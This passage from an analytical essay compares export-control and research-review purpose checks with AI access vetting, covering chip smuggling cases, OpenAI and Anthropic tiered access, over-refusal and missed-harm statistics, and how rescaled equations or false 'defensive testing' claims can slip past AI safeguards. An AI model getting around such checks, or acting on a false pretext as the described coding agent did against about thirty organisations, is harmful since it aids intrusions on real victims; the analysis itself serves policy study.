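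The purchases totaled about $2.5 billion in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors say about $510 million of servers assembled in the United States reached China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone. Super Micro is not a defendant and said it had cooperated with investigators. It put the two employees on leave and ended its relationship with the contractor. The Bureau of Industry and Security reports that its enforcement office co-led the investigation but does not say what prompted it.

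If the allegations are true, the scheme combined a false statement of use with a middleman, and people connected to the seller helped with both. Exporters are supposed to question doubtful customers, but people on the seller's side would have been helping this customer write the answers. Prosecutors also described dummy servers, so an inspector who counted machines in a warehouse might have found the right number without learning anything about where the real ones were.

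### Not asking

None of these three cases is a pure example of deliberate ignorance. Some Cadence employees knew who the customer was, Applied Materials was wrong about the law rather than the buyer, and prosecutors accuse the Super Micro defendants of running the scheme. Published examples may be scarce partly because deliberate ignorance is hard to prove. Investigators need evidence that somebody chose not to ask, and people have little reason to record that choice.

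The "reason to know" standard helps with this problem. The bureau pointed out that Cadence's equipment was on the university's campus and that CSCC shared staff with NUDT. A company that knew those facts would have had trouble claiming ignorance, even if no employee had written an incriminating email.

Suppliers can also fail to ask by accident. In a case against the German company Exyte, the Bureau of Industry and Security found that a Chinese subsidiary had arranged transfers to a listed SMIC company without noticing that they needed a license, and it blamed inadequate compliance controls. The goods reach the listed company whether the supplier overlooks the rule or prefers not to know, but better training would help only with the oversight.

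### Companies that listed companies own

Searching for a name on the Entity List does not reveal who owns an unlisted customer. Traditionally, restrictions on a listed company did not apply to its legally separate subsidiaries. On September 30, 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security published the *Affiliates Rule* to change this.

The rule extends the restrictions to any foreign company that is at least 50% owned by listed parties. National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* explains that officials add the stakes together, so a company is covered if one listed firm owns 30% of it and another owns 20%. The rule also covers indirect ownership. If a listed firm owns half of company B, and B owns half of company C, then C is covered, even though the listed firm's indirect share of C is only 25%.

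The test is based on ownership, not control. A listed firm with 49% of a company's shares and most of its board seats would not automatically bring that company under the rule, although an exporter might still have to investigate. The rule would probably not have settled the Cadence case either, because CSCC was another name for the university, and the agencies describe links to Phytium through shared staff and contracts, not ownership.

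The bureau suspended the rule from November 10, 2025, six weeks after publishing it. The suspension was due to end on November 9, 2026, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended it until January 10, 2027. As of early December 2026, the rule remains suspended.

The government delayed the rule for diplomatic reasons. Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Until January 2027* (2026) connects both suspensions to a trade truce between the United States and China. In exchange, China suspended its restrictions on exports of rare earth minerals, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026). Senator Warren's July letter, published by the Senate Banking Committee, criticized the suspension because the rule would have stopped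 listed companies from avoiding the controls through companies they partly own. Her objection is fair, but in the letter she does not weigh it against what the United States got in return.

Crowell & Moring also tells exporters that the related red flag, about customers partly owned by listed companies, still applies. That advice is hard to reconcile with the bureau's notice, which suspends the rule's changes to the part of the regulations containing the red flags. An exporter who learns of such an owner would still be wise to ask questions, because the ordinary knowledge standard remains in force.

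### Renting what one cannot buy

A Chinese company that cannot import an advanced chip may be able to rent one abroad and use it over the internet, so no hardware has to enter China. Until recently, American rules restricted shipments of advanced chips much more clearly than rentals. The Bureau of Industry and Security's May 2025 statement on AI training covered rentals only as guidance.

MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* reports that Senator Maria Cantwell, in a November 2026 letter, cited news reports that Alibaba and ByteDance had trained AI models on advanced Nvidia chips in data centers outside China. If so, this route gave them much of the benefit of the chips without smuggling any. Whether it was legal is disputed. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's analysis, calls the bureau's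 claims about the legal status of earlier arrangements "contestable".

The end-use control on data centers that serve Chinese companies, in force since November 19, 2026, closes part of the gap. Its licensing threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure based on a chip's speed and the precision of its calculations. An Nvidia H100 chip counts for about 15,800 units, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s.

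Any threshold gives people a reason to divide a large job into smaller ones. The bureau responds by adding up the computing in linked data centers, which share work and data over a network. This method, also used to add up listed companies' shares in a customer, works only if somebody has records of all the pieces. Unlinked data centers still count separately, and an exporter that supplies one of them may not know what the client rents elsewhere.

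The rule also applies when a data center changes its customers after receiving the chips. That helps when an honest buyer's plans change, but only if somebody notices.

### Private research and the horsepox virus

American policy on dangerous research depends mainly on federal grants, so it can also fail to cover work because of where it is done or who pays for it. GAO concluded in January 2023 that the health department's oversight of privately funded research on enhanced pathogens was limited.

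The reconstruction of the horsepox virus is the best-known example of several limits on jurisdiction applying at once. In July 2017, journalists reported that scientists at the University of Alberta in Canada had made the virus from synthetic DNA. Tonix Pharmaceuticals, an American drug company, paid for the work, which was meant to help develop a smallpox vaccine. Horsepox is not known to be a serious threat to people, but it is related to the smallpox virus, and critics worried about the precedent.

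The American dual-use policies did not apply, for several reasons that had nothing to do with whether the experiment was wise:

- The laboratory was in Canada.
- The money was private.
- The policies of 2012 and 2014 applied to 15 agents and toxins, which included the smallpox virus but not horsepox.
- The 2017 framework concerned pathogens likely to spread widely and uncontrollably among people, and horsepox is not one.

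The American government had no general power to review the experiment, even though the sponsor was based in the United States. Nobody had to lie or use a front company to avoid American review, and nobody seems to have chosen Canada for that purpose. The work was still subject to some regulation, since Canada's law on pathogens applies to private laboratories.

Jurisdiction can determine whether an experiment must be reviewed, even when the virus and the scientists' intentions are identical. Suppose somebody proposed the same experiment today at an American university with a federal grant. Reconstituting an extinct agent is one of the seven outcomes in the 2026 policy, so reviewers who accepted that horsepox was extinct would have to consider whether the consequences for society could be serious. If a company paid for the experiment but the university had federal money for other projects,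 the university would still have to assess it and report it if it met the policy's definitions. A private American laboratory with no federal money would have no such duty.

### How much evasion comes to light

Known cases give only a lower bound on evasion, because a case becomes known only if somebody notices the violation, investigators can prove it, and the government announces the result. Suppose there are 1,000 violations in a year, investigators notice a fifth of them, and they can prove half of those. The public will hear of at most 100. The maximum is also 100 if there are 5,000 violations and investigators notice one in 25 and can prove half of those.

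Recent figures look especially low because cases take years to settle. Cadence settled almost ten years after its first admitted violation, in September 2015, and Applied Materials more than five years after its first. A count of cases at the end of 2020 would have missed both, and a count made today will probably miss some that are now under way.

The official totals do not measure evasion of purpose-based review either. The Bureau of Industry and Security counts 65 criminal convictions, 53 completed administrative actions, 455 warning letters, 705 detentions of goods and 232 seizures in fiscal 2025. But the convictions include people who smuggled guns to Mexico or shipped stolen cars. Penalty totals are also a poor guide to the number of violations. The bureau reported $108 million in civil penalties for calendar 2025, up from $10 million the year before, but Cadence alone accounted for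 $95 million of the 2025 total. Indictments rose from 112 to 162, which could mean more crime, better detection or a greater willingness to prosecute.

End-use checks should be more informative, because officials choose recipients before knowing what they will find. But the bureau's report for fiscal 2025 gives the number of checks, not the number with unfavorable results. The closest figure is from fiscal 2023, when a quarter of checks led to follow-up, but it does not separate diversion from failed visits. A published breakdown into confirmed diversion, failed visits and satisfactory results would be much more useful.

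Outside researchers can sometimes estimate the total number of chips reaching China. The research institute Epoch AI puts it at between 290,000 and 1.6 million advanced Nvidia chips through 2025, according to The Blaze's *Nvidia scandal gets crazier* (2026). The range is very wide, and The Blaze is a partisan outlet reporting the estimate secondhand. The Bureau of Industry and Security calls the Super Micro case the largest semiconductor smuggling case on record. At a guess of $40,000 of server value per chip, the $2.5 billion in that case would buy about 62,500 chips, less than a quarter of even the low estimate. If that estimate is roughly right, most of the chips reached China outside the largest known case.

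In principle, officials could estimate the missing cases by comparing two independent sources. If inspectors found $a$ diversions, whistleblowers reported $b$, and $c$ appeared on both lists, the total would be roughly

$$N\approx\frac{ab}{c}$$

If inspectors found 40 cases, whistleblowers reported 30, and 6 were on both lists, the estimated total would be 200, although the two lists together contain only 64. The sources are unlikely to be fully independent, because both will tend to find the clumsiest schemes. That would make the overlap too large and the estimate too low.

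Journalists provide another source. Yang (2026), in *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show*, relied on records rather than an official announcement.

Officials can also notice a possible problem long before they act on it. The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed, a data-center operator based in Singapore, in 2024 over suspected diversion of chips to China. It visited a site with the Singaporean authorities in June 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company that month. CBS News' *Trump administration adds Megaspeed to trade blacklist after Jensen Huang scandal* reports that the administration added the company to the Entity List only in late November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said other agencies had favored the listing for months.

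Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) found no public charges or court filings as of December 1. Evasion is therefore unproven, but the case shows that 17 months can pass between a site visit and a public warning to other exporters.

### Whether cost and delay are enough

Defenders of export controls often reply that the controls are still useful when buyers evade them. A buyer who has to use middlemen pays more, waits longer, and may receive machines without proper servicing. If this delays a weapons program by two years, other countries have two more years to prepare. These defenders care less about the number of violations than about how much harder the controls make each one.

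The Applied Materials order contains unusually direct evidence that setting up another route takes time, even for a determined and well-funded supplier. The company made its last unlicensed direct shipment to SMIC on September 21, 2020, and its first through the Korean process on March 23, 2021, six months later. It had to expand its Korean facility and buy test equipment. SMIC urged it to ship quickly because the wait for the implanters was holding up the expansion of a factory.

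The same order also contains evidence against the argument. Applied Materials believed that foreign competitors could quickly make most of what it sold to SMIC, and a manager warned in January 2021 that several were "knocking on their door". If SMIC had bought from them, American controls would have changed the supplier without delaying the factory much. Applied Materials had an interest in believing this, since it was a reason to hurry, but it is still true that a control delays a buyer only until it finds the next-best source.

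Slow licensing also gave the company more reason to go through Korea. It applied for licenses to ship directly from Massachusetts while it was building up the Korean process, and it sped up the Korean work because it feared the licenses would come late or not at all. A quick refusal might not have stopped it, given its theory about the law. But delay hurts applicants as well as the people the controls are meant to stop, and some applicants respond by looking for a way around the review.

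The threat of a penalty should make suppliers more cautious, but the arithmetic is not very reassuring. Suppose a sale is worth $V$, the profit margin is $m$, and the chance of being caught and paying twice the sale's value is $p$. The expected gain from an illegal sale is

$$mV-2pV$$

which is positive whenever $p<m/2$. With a 40% margin, the sale pays on average unless the chance of being caught is above 20%. Prison, lost export privileges and damage to a company's reputation make the real deterrent stronger. On the other hand, a penalty may come many years later and fall on shareholders, while the salesperson has already received a commission.

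Cost and delay probably protect best when an item is bulky, few companies make it, and it needs regular servicing. An ion implanter fits that description fairly well, but design software doesn't, because customers can receive it over the internet. NUDT staff downloaded some of Cadence's products from the company's own portals, and at that point only correctly identifying them could have delayed them.

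## Purpose checks in current AI services

Companies that sell access to AI models also deliver their service over the internet, mostly to people they never meet. In 2026 two leading American developers, OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude), were sorting some customers by identity and intended use. The two companies write and apply the rules themselves, without a licensing office.

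Both are most developed in computer security. Security researchers often prove that a flaw in a program matters by writing an *exploit*, which is code that uses the flaw to break in. Criminals want the same code, so a bank testing its own website and someone planning to rob the bank can send a model exactly the same request.

### OpenAI's Daybreak program

In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the first model it placed at its "Critical" level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that a model at this level, with the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The public release has safeguards that make the model decline this kind of work. Fortune (2026) reported that only a handful of partners would get Astra's most advanced cyber capabilities.

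OpenAI uses a program called Daybreak to decide who else gets more access than the public. It started the program in February 2026 as Trusted Access for Cyber, with an automated identity check for individuals, and divided it into two tiers in August.

| Access | Who can apply | What OpenAI checks | What the user gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | No application | Only the requests themselves | Ordinary safeguards |
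| Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organizations | Identity or business, account security, planned work | Fewer refusals from several general models, but not from Astra |
| Daybreak Red | Organizations | The same, with stronger verification | Fewer refusals from Astra, and a specialist model, GPT-5.6 Cyber |
| GPT-6 Cyber | Red organizations | A separate approval, and usually the network addresses that requests come from | OpenAI's strongest security model, released in November 2026 |

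An individual applicant must be an adult with a paid plan, protect the account with a physical security key, and prove their identity. OpenAI may also ask about the applicant's organization, security skills and planned work. A company fills in an intake form and goes through a "Know Your Business" check by Persona, an identity-verification firm. OpenAI then checks eligibility and suitability itself, according to its *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*. Identity is therefore the most thoroughly checked part of the application. The planned work is a stated use, much like the one on an export form, and OpenAI also relies on legal attestations.

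OpenAI has one advantage over a licensing officer in judging a customer's stated use. Its cyber abuse policy covers dual-use activities carried out with malicious intent, without authorization, or beyond the authorized scope. A contract or letter can prove that a system's owner gave permission, so a reviewer can ask for that proof without guessing at anyone's motives. In everyday use, though, OpenAI leaves customers responsible for staying within the approved scope.

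OpenAI also trained GPT-6 Cyber to attack only the systems that the user has named. One test placed a tempting service outside the permitted scope. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) reports that the model left the service alone in 99.93% of runs, and in all runs when it also had OpenAI's safety instructions. This is a good result for preventing the model from straying outside its scope, but it offers no protection against a customer who lies about which systems he owns, because the model will treat those systems as permitted targets.

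OpenAI makes every access decision itself, like an exporter that issues its own licenses. Fortune reports that the company sees sales to security teams as a critical revenue stream, which gives it a reason to approve access. But OpenAI tells customers that a purchase or contract does not guarantee access, and an approval that led to a widely publicized break-in would hurt it far more than one lost sale.

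OpenAI's instructions to applicants give no deadline for a decision. Identity checks are automated, so some answers are presumably quick, but rejected applicants learn very little. If verification fails, OpenAI's support staff cannot override the result or explain the checks behind it, whereas an American agency that wants to deny an export license must give its legal basis. OpenAI also admits that it removed some Blue users' access because of a technical fault in its verification process. They had to reapply, with no guarantee of approval. In a forum thread, *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, one user describes losing access a day after the welcome email. In another, *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification*, a user who had been in the program since April describes opening a new account, passing the identity check and still being refused.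 These complaints don't show how often the process goes wrong, but they do show that a mistake can shut an honest user out of the program.

After approving a customer, OpenAI can monitor its activity much more closely than an exporter can monitor a buyer's, because the model never leaves OpenAI's computers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company now monitors its frontier models in most internal and external settings. For Astra, it monitors all tool use for signs that the model itself is misbehaving. For GPT-6 Cyber, it also looks for actions outside the user's authorization. This monitoring requires access to the traffic, but some business customers have Zero Data Retention, which means OpenAI doesn't keep what they send. Daybreak does not include Zero Data Retention by default, and customers who have it generally need an extra safeguard, Private Safety Processing,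 before they can use GPT-6 Cyber through OpenAI's API.

Customers may not resell their access, share it with outsiders or build it into a product. These conditions resemble the ban on resale in an export license, but OpenAI can enforce them better because it can shut off a customer's account, while nobody can shut off a motor that has already been exported. However, OpenAI can't see what happens to an answer after it leaves the service, and an approved customer can then send an exploit to anyone.

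### One model under two names

Anthropic handles the problem by giving different users different safeguards. In June 2026 it introduced Claude Fable 5 for the public and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of security defenders and infrastructure providers. Anthropic says both are the same underlying model, with the safeguards lifted in some areas for Mythos 5. The first Mythos 5 users got access through Project Glasswing, which involves the US government. Working with the government could give Anthropic intelligence about a doubtful customer that an identity check can't supply.

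When Fable 5's safeguards trigger, the service passes the request to an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, rather than simply refusing it. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that this happens with certain requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and with some that look like attempts to train a rival model on Claude's answers. The reasoning is that Opus 4.8 cannot complete the dangerous requests.

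Answering flagged requests with an older, weaker model limits the harm done when a safeguard flags a legitimate request. A chemistry teacher whose harmless question triggers the safeguard still gets an answer, and for most classroom questions the older model's answer will be good enough. A scientist whose work needs the stronger model loses more. The arrangement's safety also depends on the weaker model being unable to give much dangerous help, so Anthropic will have to choose the substitute carefully as even its older models become capable.

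Anthropic kept the two-version design for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in September. Its *System Card* (2026) describes them as two configurations of one model, with additional safeguards on Fable 5.1 that prevent certain tasks in "high-risk, dual-use domains such as biology and cybersecurity". In export-control terms, the two are the same item, and the customer's identity determines which configuration they receive.

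### Vetting biologists

Vetting is harder in biology because nobody owns influenza, so a virologist can't show the equivalent of a system owner's permission. A developer can instead ask whether the applicant belongs to a real laboratory with a biosafety committee. Membership is useful evidence about the end user, but the laboratories that produced the flu papers would easily have passed this check.

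OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) warned that a model might help people with minimal expertise recreate known biological threats and might help highly skilled people make weapons. OpenAI wrote that access to laboratories and materials was still a barrier, but not an absolute one. When it released GPT-5 that August, the company announced a program that would give vetted life-science customers access to a less restricted version of the model.

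Such checks matter more because the 2026 research policy exempts most purely computational work. If a scientist uses an AI model to design an altered virus but does no laboratory work, the AI company's safeguards may be the first check on the project.

### How often AI models misjudge requests

Most users don't submit an application, so software has to judge their requests one at a time. System-level safeguards screen requests and can block them or send them to another model. The model itself is also trained to decline some of the requests that reach it.

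OpenAI measured both layers when it launched the Blue and Red tiers. It collected requests for advanced attack work, such as linking several exploits together or getting around a login, and counted how many each model completed. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) gives the results:

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | 1.5% |
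| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Although OpenAI had verified these users, Blue access made almost no difference here. It removes the screening outside the model, but the refusals came from the model's own training.

The improvement from 57.3% to 95.0% cannot come from knowing more about the customers, because both specialist models serve vetted ones. In an example OpenAI published, somebody asks for a tool that gets past the password store on a Mac and reads the browser's cookies. GPT-5.5-Cyber refused the request and GPT-5.6-Cyber accepted it, although only their training differed and the user, wording and purpose were the same.

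These percentages are not error rates, because a model that answered everything would score 100%. The test has no separate group of malicious requests, so it does not measure the harm that extra answers might do.

National CIO Review's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Reaches ‘Critical’ Cybersecurity Level* reports OpenAI's figures for missed harms, from tests in which people tried to get around the safeguards. Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited cyber requests and missed 8.5%, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% and missed 41%. Ordinary misuse should get through less often, since most people put less effort into disguising it. But a model can miss fewer harmful requests by refusing more requests of every kind, and there are no matching figures for how often these models refuse honest ones. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) claims that Astra improved on both measures but gives no rates.

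Anthropic tuned Fable 5's safeguards conservatively, admitted that they would sometimes catch harmless requests, and said that they trigger on average in less than 5% of sessions. That figure includes both correct and mistaken triggers, and because it averages over all users, it can hide a much higher rate among specialists in security or biology. Suppose that safeguards trigger in 40 of 1,000 sessions, and that 100 of the 1,000 concern security or biology. If all the triggers fall on those 100, the overall rate is 4%, but the rate for security and biology sessions is 40%.

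A fairer test measures both kinds of error on matched requests. *FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from the data company Scale AI, does this with 500 expert-written requests for help with weapons, terrorism or other serious crime, each paired with a harmless counterpart. The researchers scored answers to the harmful requests from 0 to 100 for risk, using a checklist written for each request, and counted refusals of the harmless ones. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a low risk score of 14 but refused 22% of the harmless requests. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro refused only 1.4% of them but had a risk score of 66. OpenAI's o1 fell between them, with a risk score of 22 and a refusal rate of 5.2%. Newer models have replaced all three, so the scores are mainly evidence of how differently developers had handled the same trade-off.

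The hardest dual-use requests would not fit into that benchmark at all. Its harmful and harmless versions have different wording, so a careful enough reader can tell them apart. If the bank's tester and the robber send the same words, no reader can. Let $q(x)$ be the share of people sending the text $x$ who mean harm. A judge who sees only the text and has to say yes or no will, at best, be wrong at a rate of

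$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min\{q(x),\,1-q(x)\}\big]$$

averaged over all the texts that people send. If one sender in ten of a particular text is malicious, answering is wrong 10% of the time and refusing is wrong 90% of the time. A more intelligent judge would have the same error rate. To do better, it needs evidence from outside the request, such as a verified identity or the user's earlier conduct.

OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more conservatively, and on more dual-use topics, for users the company has flagged as potentially high risk. OpenAI's safety overview doesn't specify what leads to a flag or whether flagged users can find out, whereas an exporter's customer can check whether it is on the Entity List.

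### Judging the answer instead of the person

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it argued that safety training should rely less on guesses about intent. It had trained earlier models either to answer a request fully or to refuse it. OpenAI gave the example of a user who asks how much energy it takes to ignite a firework material. The user might be preparing a holiday display or trying to build a bomb, and if the model can only comply or refuse, its response depends on a guess about which is true.

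OpenAI's alternative, *safe completions*, scores the model's answers during training. An answer that breaks the safety policy gets a penalty that grows with the danger, and a safe answer scores higher the more helpful it is. The model can therefore do well on the firework question by explaining general precautions, leaving out the figures that would help a bomb maker, and saying where a licensed operator would find them. If a user announces a plan to hurt somebody, the model still refuses the harmful part.

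This moves the judgment from intended use to foreseeable misuse, which the grader can assess better because it has the text.

OpenAI tested the idea by comparing GPT-5 with o3, an earlier model trained to either comply or refuse. It also ran a controlled experiment with models that differed in their safety training. The experiment is better evidence, because GPT-5 differed from o3 in many other ways. OpenAI reported that the new method made answers more helpful and safer, particularly on dual-use requests, and that the remaining failures were less severe. Independent replication would be useful, because OpenAI wrote the safety policy, built the training and ran the tests.

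Safe completions have not stopped every dangerous answer. In *OpenAI's GPT 5 was labelled a high risk AI model*, Business Today cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's systems blocked most of the requests that a group of ChatGPT users made about biological weapons and poisons, but gave some users step-by-step answers that a person with high-school biology could follow. OpenAI reportedly suspended the accounts but worried that stricter safeguards would block health researchers. The report gives no rates, so it is evidence only that failures happen. Users can also combine individually harmless answers into something dangerous, because a rule about one answer doesn't consider what the user has already learned elsewhere.

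### When a partial answer is enough

A simple model shows where safe completions should work. Suppose a full answer is worth $V$ to an honest user and lets a malicious one do harm $H$, and a share $q$ of the people asking are malicious. A partial answer keeps a fraction $a$ of the value and a fraction $b$ of the harm. The average net benefits are

$$\text{full: }(1-q)V-qH,\qquad \text{partial: }a(1-q)V-bqH,\qquad \text{refusal: }0$$

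Write $R=(1-q)V/(qH)$ for the ratio of expected benefit to expected harm from a full answer. The partial answer is then the best of the three when

$$\frac{b}{a}<R<\frac{1-b}{1-a}$$

Some value of $R$ satisfies this only if $a>b$, which means a partial answer must preserve a larger share of the benefit than of the danger. General advice about fireworks probably does. If $a=0.6$ and $b=0.1$, such advice is the best choice for any $R$ between about 0.17 and 2.25.

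Suppose one user in 100 is malicious and the harm is 200 times the value. Then $R$ is about 0.5, and the partial answer is best. If vetting reduces the malicious share to one in 1,000, $R$ rises to about 5 and the full answer becomes best, even though its content is the same. OpenAI can therefore consistently defend both safe completions for the public and fuller answers for verified users.

The model also shows that safe completions can't help when the dangerous detail is the whole value of the answer. In that case, $a$ and $b$ are about equal, and no partial answer is useful. For example, a tester who has to prove that a flaw can be exploited gains little from a paragraph about the importance of updates. The service must either answer such a request in full or refuse it, and the decision depends on $q$.

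OpenAI's guide for new Daybreak customers suggests that they test their access by asking for a demonstration exploit for a publicly known flaw in React, a widely used tool for building websites. With the right access, the model may build an exploit that runs only on the user's own machine and confirm that the corrected software resists it. In the guide's sample refusal for users without that access, the model declines to build the exploit but offers a tool for checking whether a system is vulnerable, along with advice on detection and repair. That answer would satisfy many website owners, but not a professional whose client wants proof.

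### The case for verified users

Security workers complained about general safeguards well before Astra. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders faced high refusal rates across the leading models. OpenAI concedes that its system-level screening can block legitimate defensive work. It also warned that Astra's safeguards might mistake ordinary activity for misuse, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

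The benefits of answering these people can be large. OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that its maker, Mozilla, rated as high severity and has fixed in many cases. The technology chief of SpecterOps, a security company with early access to GPT-5.6-Cyber, said the model finished some work in under a day that earlier models had failed to resolve in weeks. OpenAI chose to publish that testimonial, so it is likely to be one of the better ones, and the Firefox flaws are stronger evidence.

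Verification still checks who users are more than what they intend to do. A verified employee can turn dishonest, and a thief can take over an honest employee's account. OpenAI presumably requires hardware keys to prevent such theft. The checks also favor people with institutional backing. Individuals can apply only for Blue, and Daybreak is unavailable in some countries. A skilled independent researcher may therefore get weaker tools than a mediocre team at a large company, much as export officials treat some honest buyers worse because of where they live.

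The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* reports that some security researchers complain that Blue's limits put them at a disadvantage. Attackers can download *open-weight* models, which run on the user's own computer, and remove the safeguards. This is the foreign-supplier problem from export control. The argument is good when the downloadable models are nearly as capable as the restricted ones, but weaker for tasks that only the newest models can do, which are the tasks Red access is meant to control.

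Restrictions may not last long. Two weeks after OpenAI limited GPT-6 Cyber to approved teams, it put its GPT-6.2 models on general sale. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Unlocks Cyber Power as Google Slashes AI Costs* describes their cyber capabilities as comparable, but it goes too far when it concludes that banks must now assume attackers have the same tools as defenders. GPT-6.2 Astra keeps its standard safeguards for the public and even for Blue users, so an attacker who buys the model can't get all of its help. But for anyone who hasn't applied to Daybreak, the protection now consists of software that judges requests one at a time, with no prior check on who is asking.

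## Reviewing formal requests to an AI solver

The safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic can check what users write in their own words, but a solver receives only equations. *Safety without alignment* (2023), like the STEM AI proposal, is a plan to limit what AI systems can do by themselves. It describes a sandbox of specialized systems that can act on the world only through theorem provers, but it does not limit what people can do with the theorems.

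Several proposals borrow from export control or research review, but for models that talk to users directly rather than through a translator. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, suggests asking users of a model with dual-use abilities for a statement of intended use, and compares this to the committees that review dual-use research. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, would sort a model's answers into risk categories, drawing on the dual-use research policy, and require stronger credentials for the riskier ones. *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models* (2023) adapts that policy's categories to language models. The proposals that divide the work between a translator and a solver don't seem to discuss licensing officers or review committees. Comparing the translator with an exporter or a scientist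 is therefore an inference from the records of export control and research review, and nobody appears to have tested it on a working system.

### The case for letting the translator decide

The argument for giving the translator the decision has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A formal request hides what its answer is for.
2. The translator hears the stated use.
3. Whoever hears the stated use can judge it.
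4. Therefore, the translator should decide which requests reach the solver.

#### What the equations give away

The trajectory problem hides its use well, and ordinary engineering practice can hide it better. The mass and drag figures might hint at a particular aircraft, but engineers often rescale a problem before solving it, because computers handle numbers near 1 more reliably. Let $L$ be the distance to the destination and $m_0$ the starting mass. Measure speed in units of $V=\sqrt{u_{\max}L/m_0}$ and time in units of $L/V$, and write $w$, $\mu$ and $q$ for the rescaled velocity, mass and thrust. The equations of motion become

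$$\mu\dot w=q-\alpha|w|w+\mu\gamma,\qquad \dot\mu=-\beta|q|,\qquad |q|\le 1$$

$$\alpha=\frac{kL}{m_0},\qquad \beta=cV,\qquad \gamma=\frac{m_0g}{u_{\max}}$$

The request no longer contains kilograms or meters. A 2 kg aircraft and a 20 kg aircraft produce exactly the same request for the same route if the larger one has ten times the thrust and drag, burns fuel at the same rate per unit of thrust, and carries the same fraction of its weight as fuel. A user can rescale the problem before submitting it, and nobody would find that suspicious.

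With other formal requests, the solver can tell the subject but not the purpose. Suppose somebody asks for a proof that a web browser never writes outside the memory set aside for it. The request has to include the browser's code, so the solver can tell that it concerns software. The solver returns either a proof or, if the browser is flawed, a counterexample, which is an input that makes the browser write outside that memory. The browser's maker needs the counterexample to fix the flaw, but an attacker could use it to start building an exploit.

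Sometimes a reviewer can't tell even the subject of a formal request. *A List of things I might do with a Proof Oracle*, a forum post, includes a plan to emulate a human being by recording their actions in virtual reality and finding a simple neural network that predicts them. The solver would receive this as a curve-fitting problem with a large file of numbers.

A filter on the solver could compare each request with a list of forbidden problems, but it would have to recognize them in disguise. In *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, Franco and Gershenson (2026) report that no algorithm can always predict whether an AI agent that combines a language model with a general computing device will run a program equivalent to a given dangerous one. If the agent's memory and running time are limited, an algorithm can predict this, but the problem is PSPACE-complete, and all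 known methods for such problems can take impractically long on large cases. These results concern agents and the worst case, so a filter on formal requests might still catch most disguises. But rescaling an aircraft takes only a few lines of algebra, and a filter that looks for familiar masses and thrusts would miss it.

#### What the translator hears

The translator receives at most a claim about the use. An engineer who can write her own equations may paste them in without mentioning a clinic or a barracks, and the translator then has no more information about the use than the solver does. An operator could require an explanation, but the engineer could get a plausible one from any chatbot.

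Attackers have already used a false explanation to get an AI agent's help. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes a spying campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The operators convinced Anthropic's coding agent that it was doing defensive security testing, which is the same explanation an honest tester would have given. The agent then carried out an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work against about thirty organizations, and a small number of the intrusions succeeded.

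Wybitul concludes that a model shouldn't rely on context that comes only from the user, and that a developer should verify facts about the user, such as identity, employer or professional certificates. This is right, but it weakens the case for the translator, because a company can check a passport or a laboratory's certificate without a conversation. The translator therefore has no advantage in obtaining the best evidence.

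The stated use can also differ from the problem that the translator writes. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) warns that it is difficult to specify a task for an AI system without a substantial gap between the specification and what people intended. Someone might create such a gap by accident, for example by forgetting a rule about staying clear of houses. A dishonest user could exploit it by describing a delivery, then requesting small changes until the equations describe an attack. Somebody therefore has to compare the final equations with the approved use.

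#### Hearing a purpose and judging it

To judge a claim, a reviewer needs technical knowledge, intelligence about the user and a sense of what is normal. A translator with wide general knowledge has a lot of technical knowledge and some sense of what is normal. It might know how far small drones fly and how much blood a rural clinic uses. But it has no intelligence about a particular user unless the operator connects it to company records or a government list.

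The translator may also lack the technical knowledge to foresee what an answer will make possible, because the solver is the more powerful model. The scientists who made the mousepox virus had the same difficulty with their own experiment. The translator could look at the solution before deciding whether to release it. This would help if the solution is a trajectory, but less if it is a long proof that the translator cannot follow.

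#### Who should make the decision

A translator might not be the right one to decide even if it were told the truth and could judge it. Exporters and scientists know their cases well, but they have a reason to approve them, so export law and research policy let others overrule them.

| | Exporter | Scientist | Translator |
|---|---|---|---|
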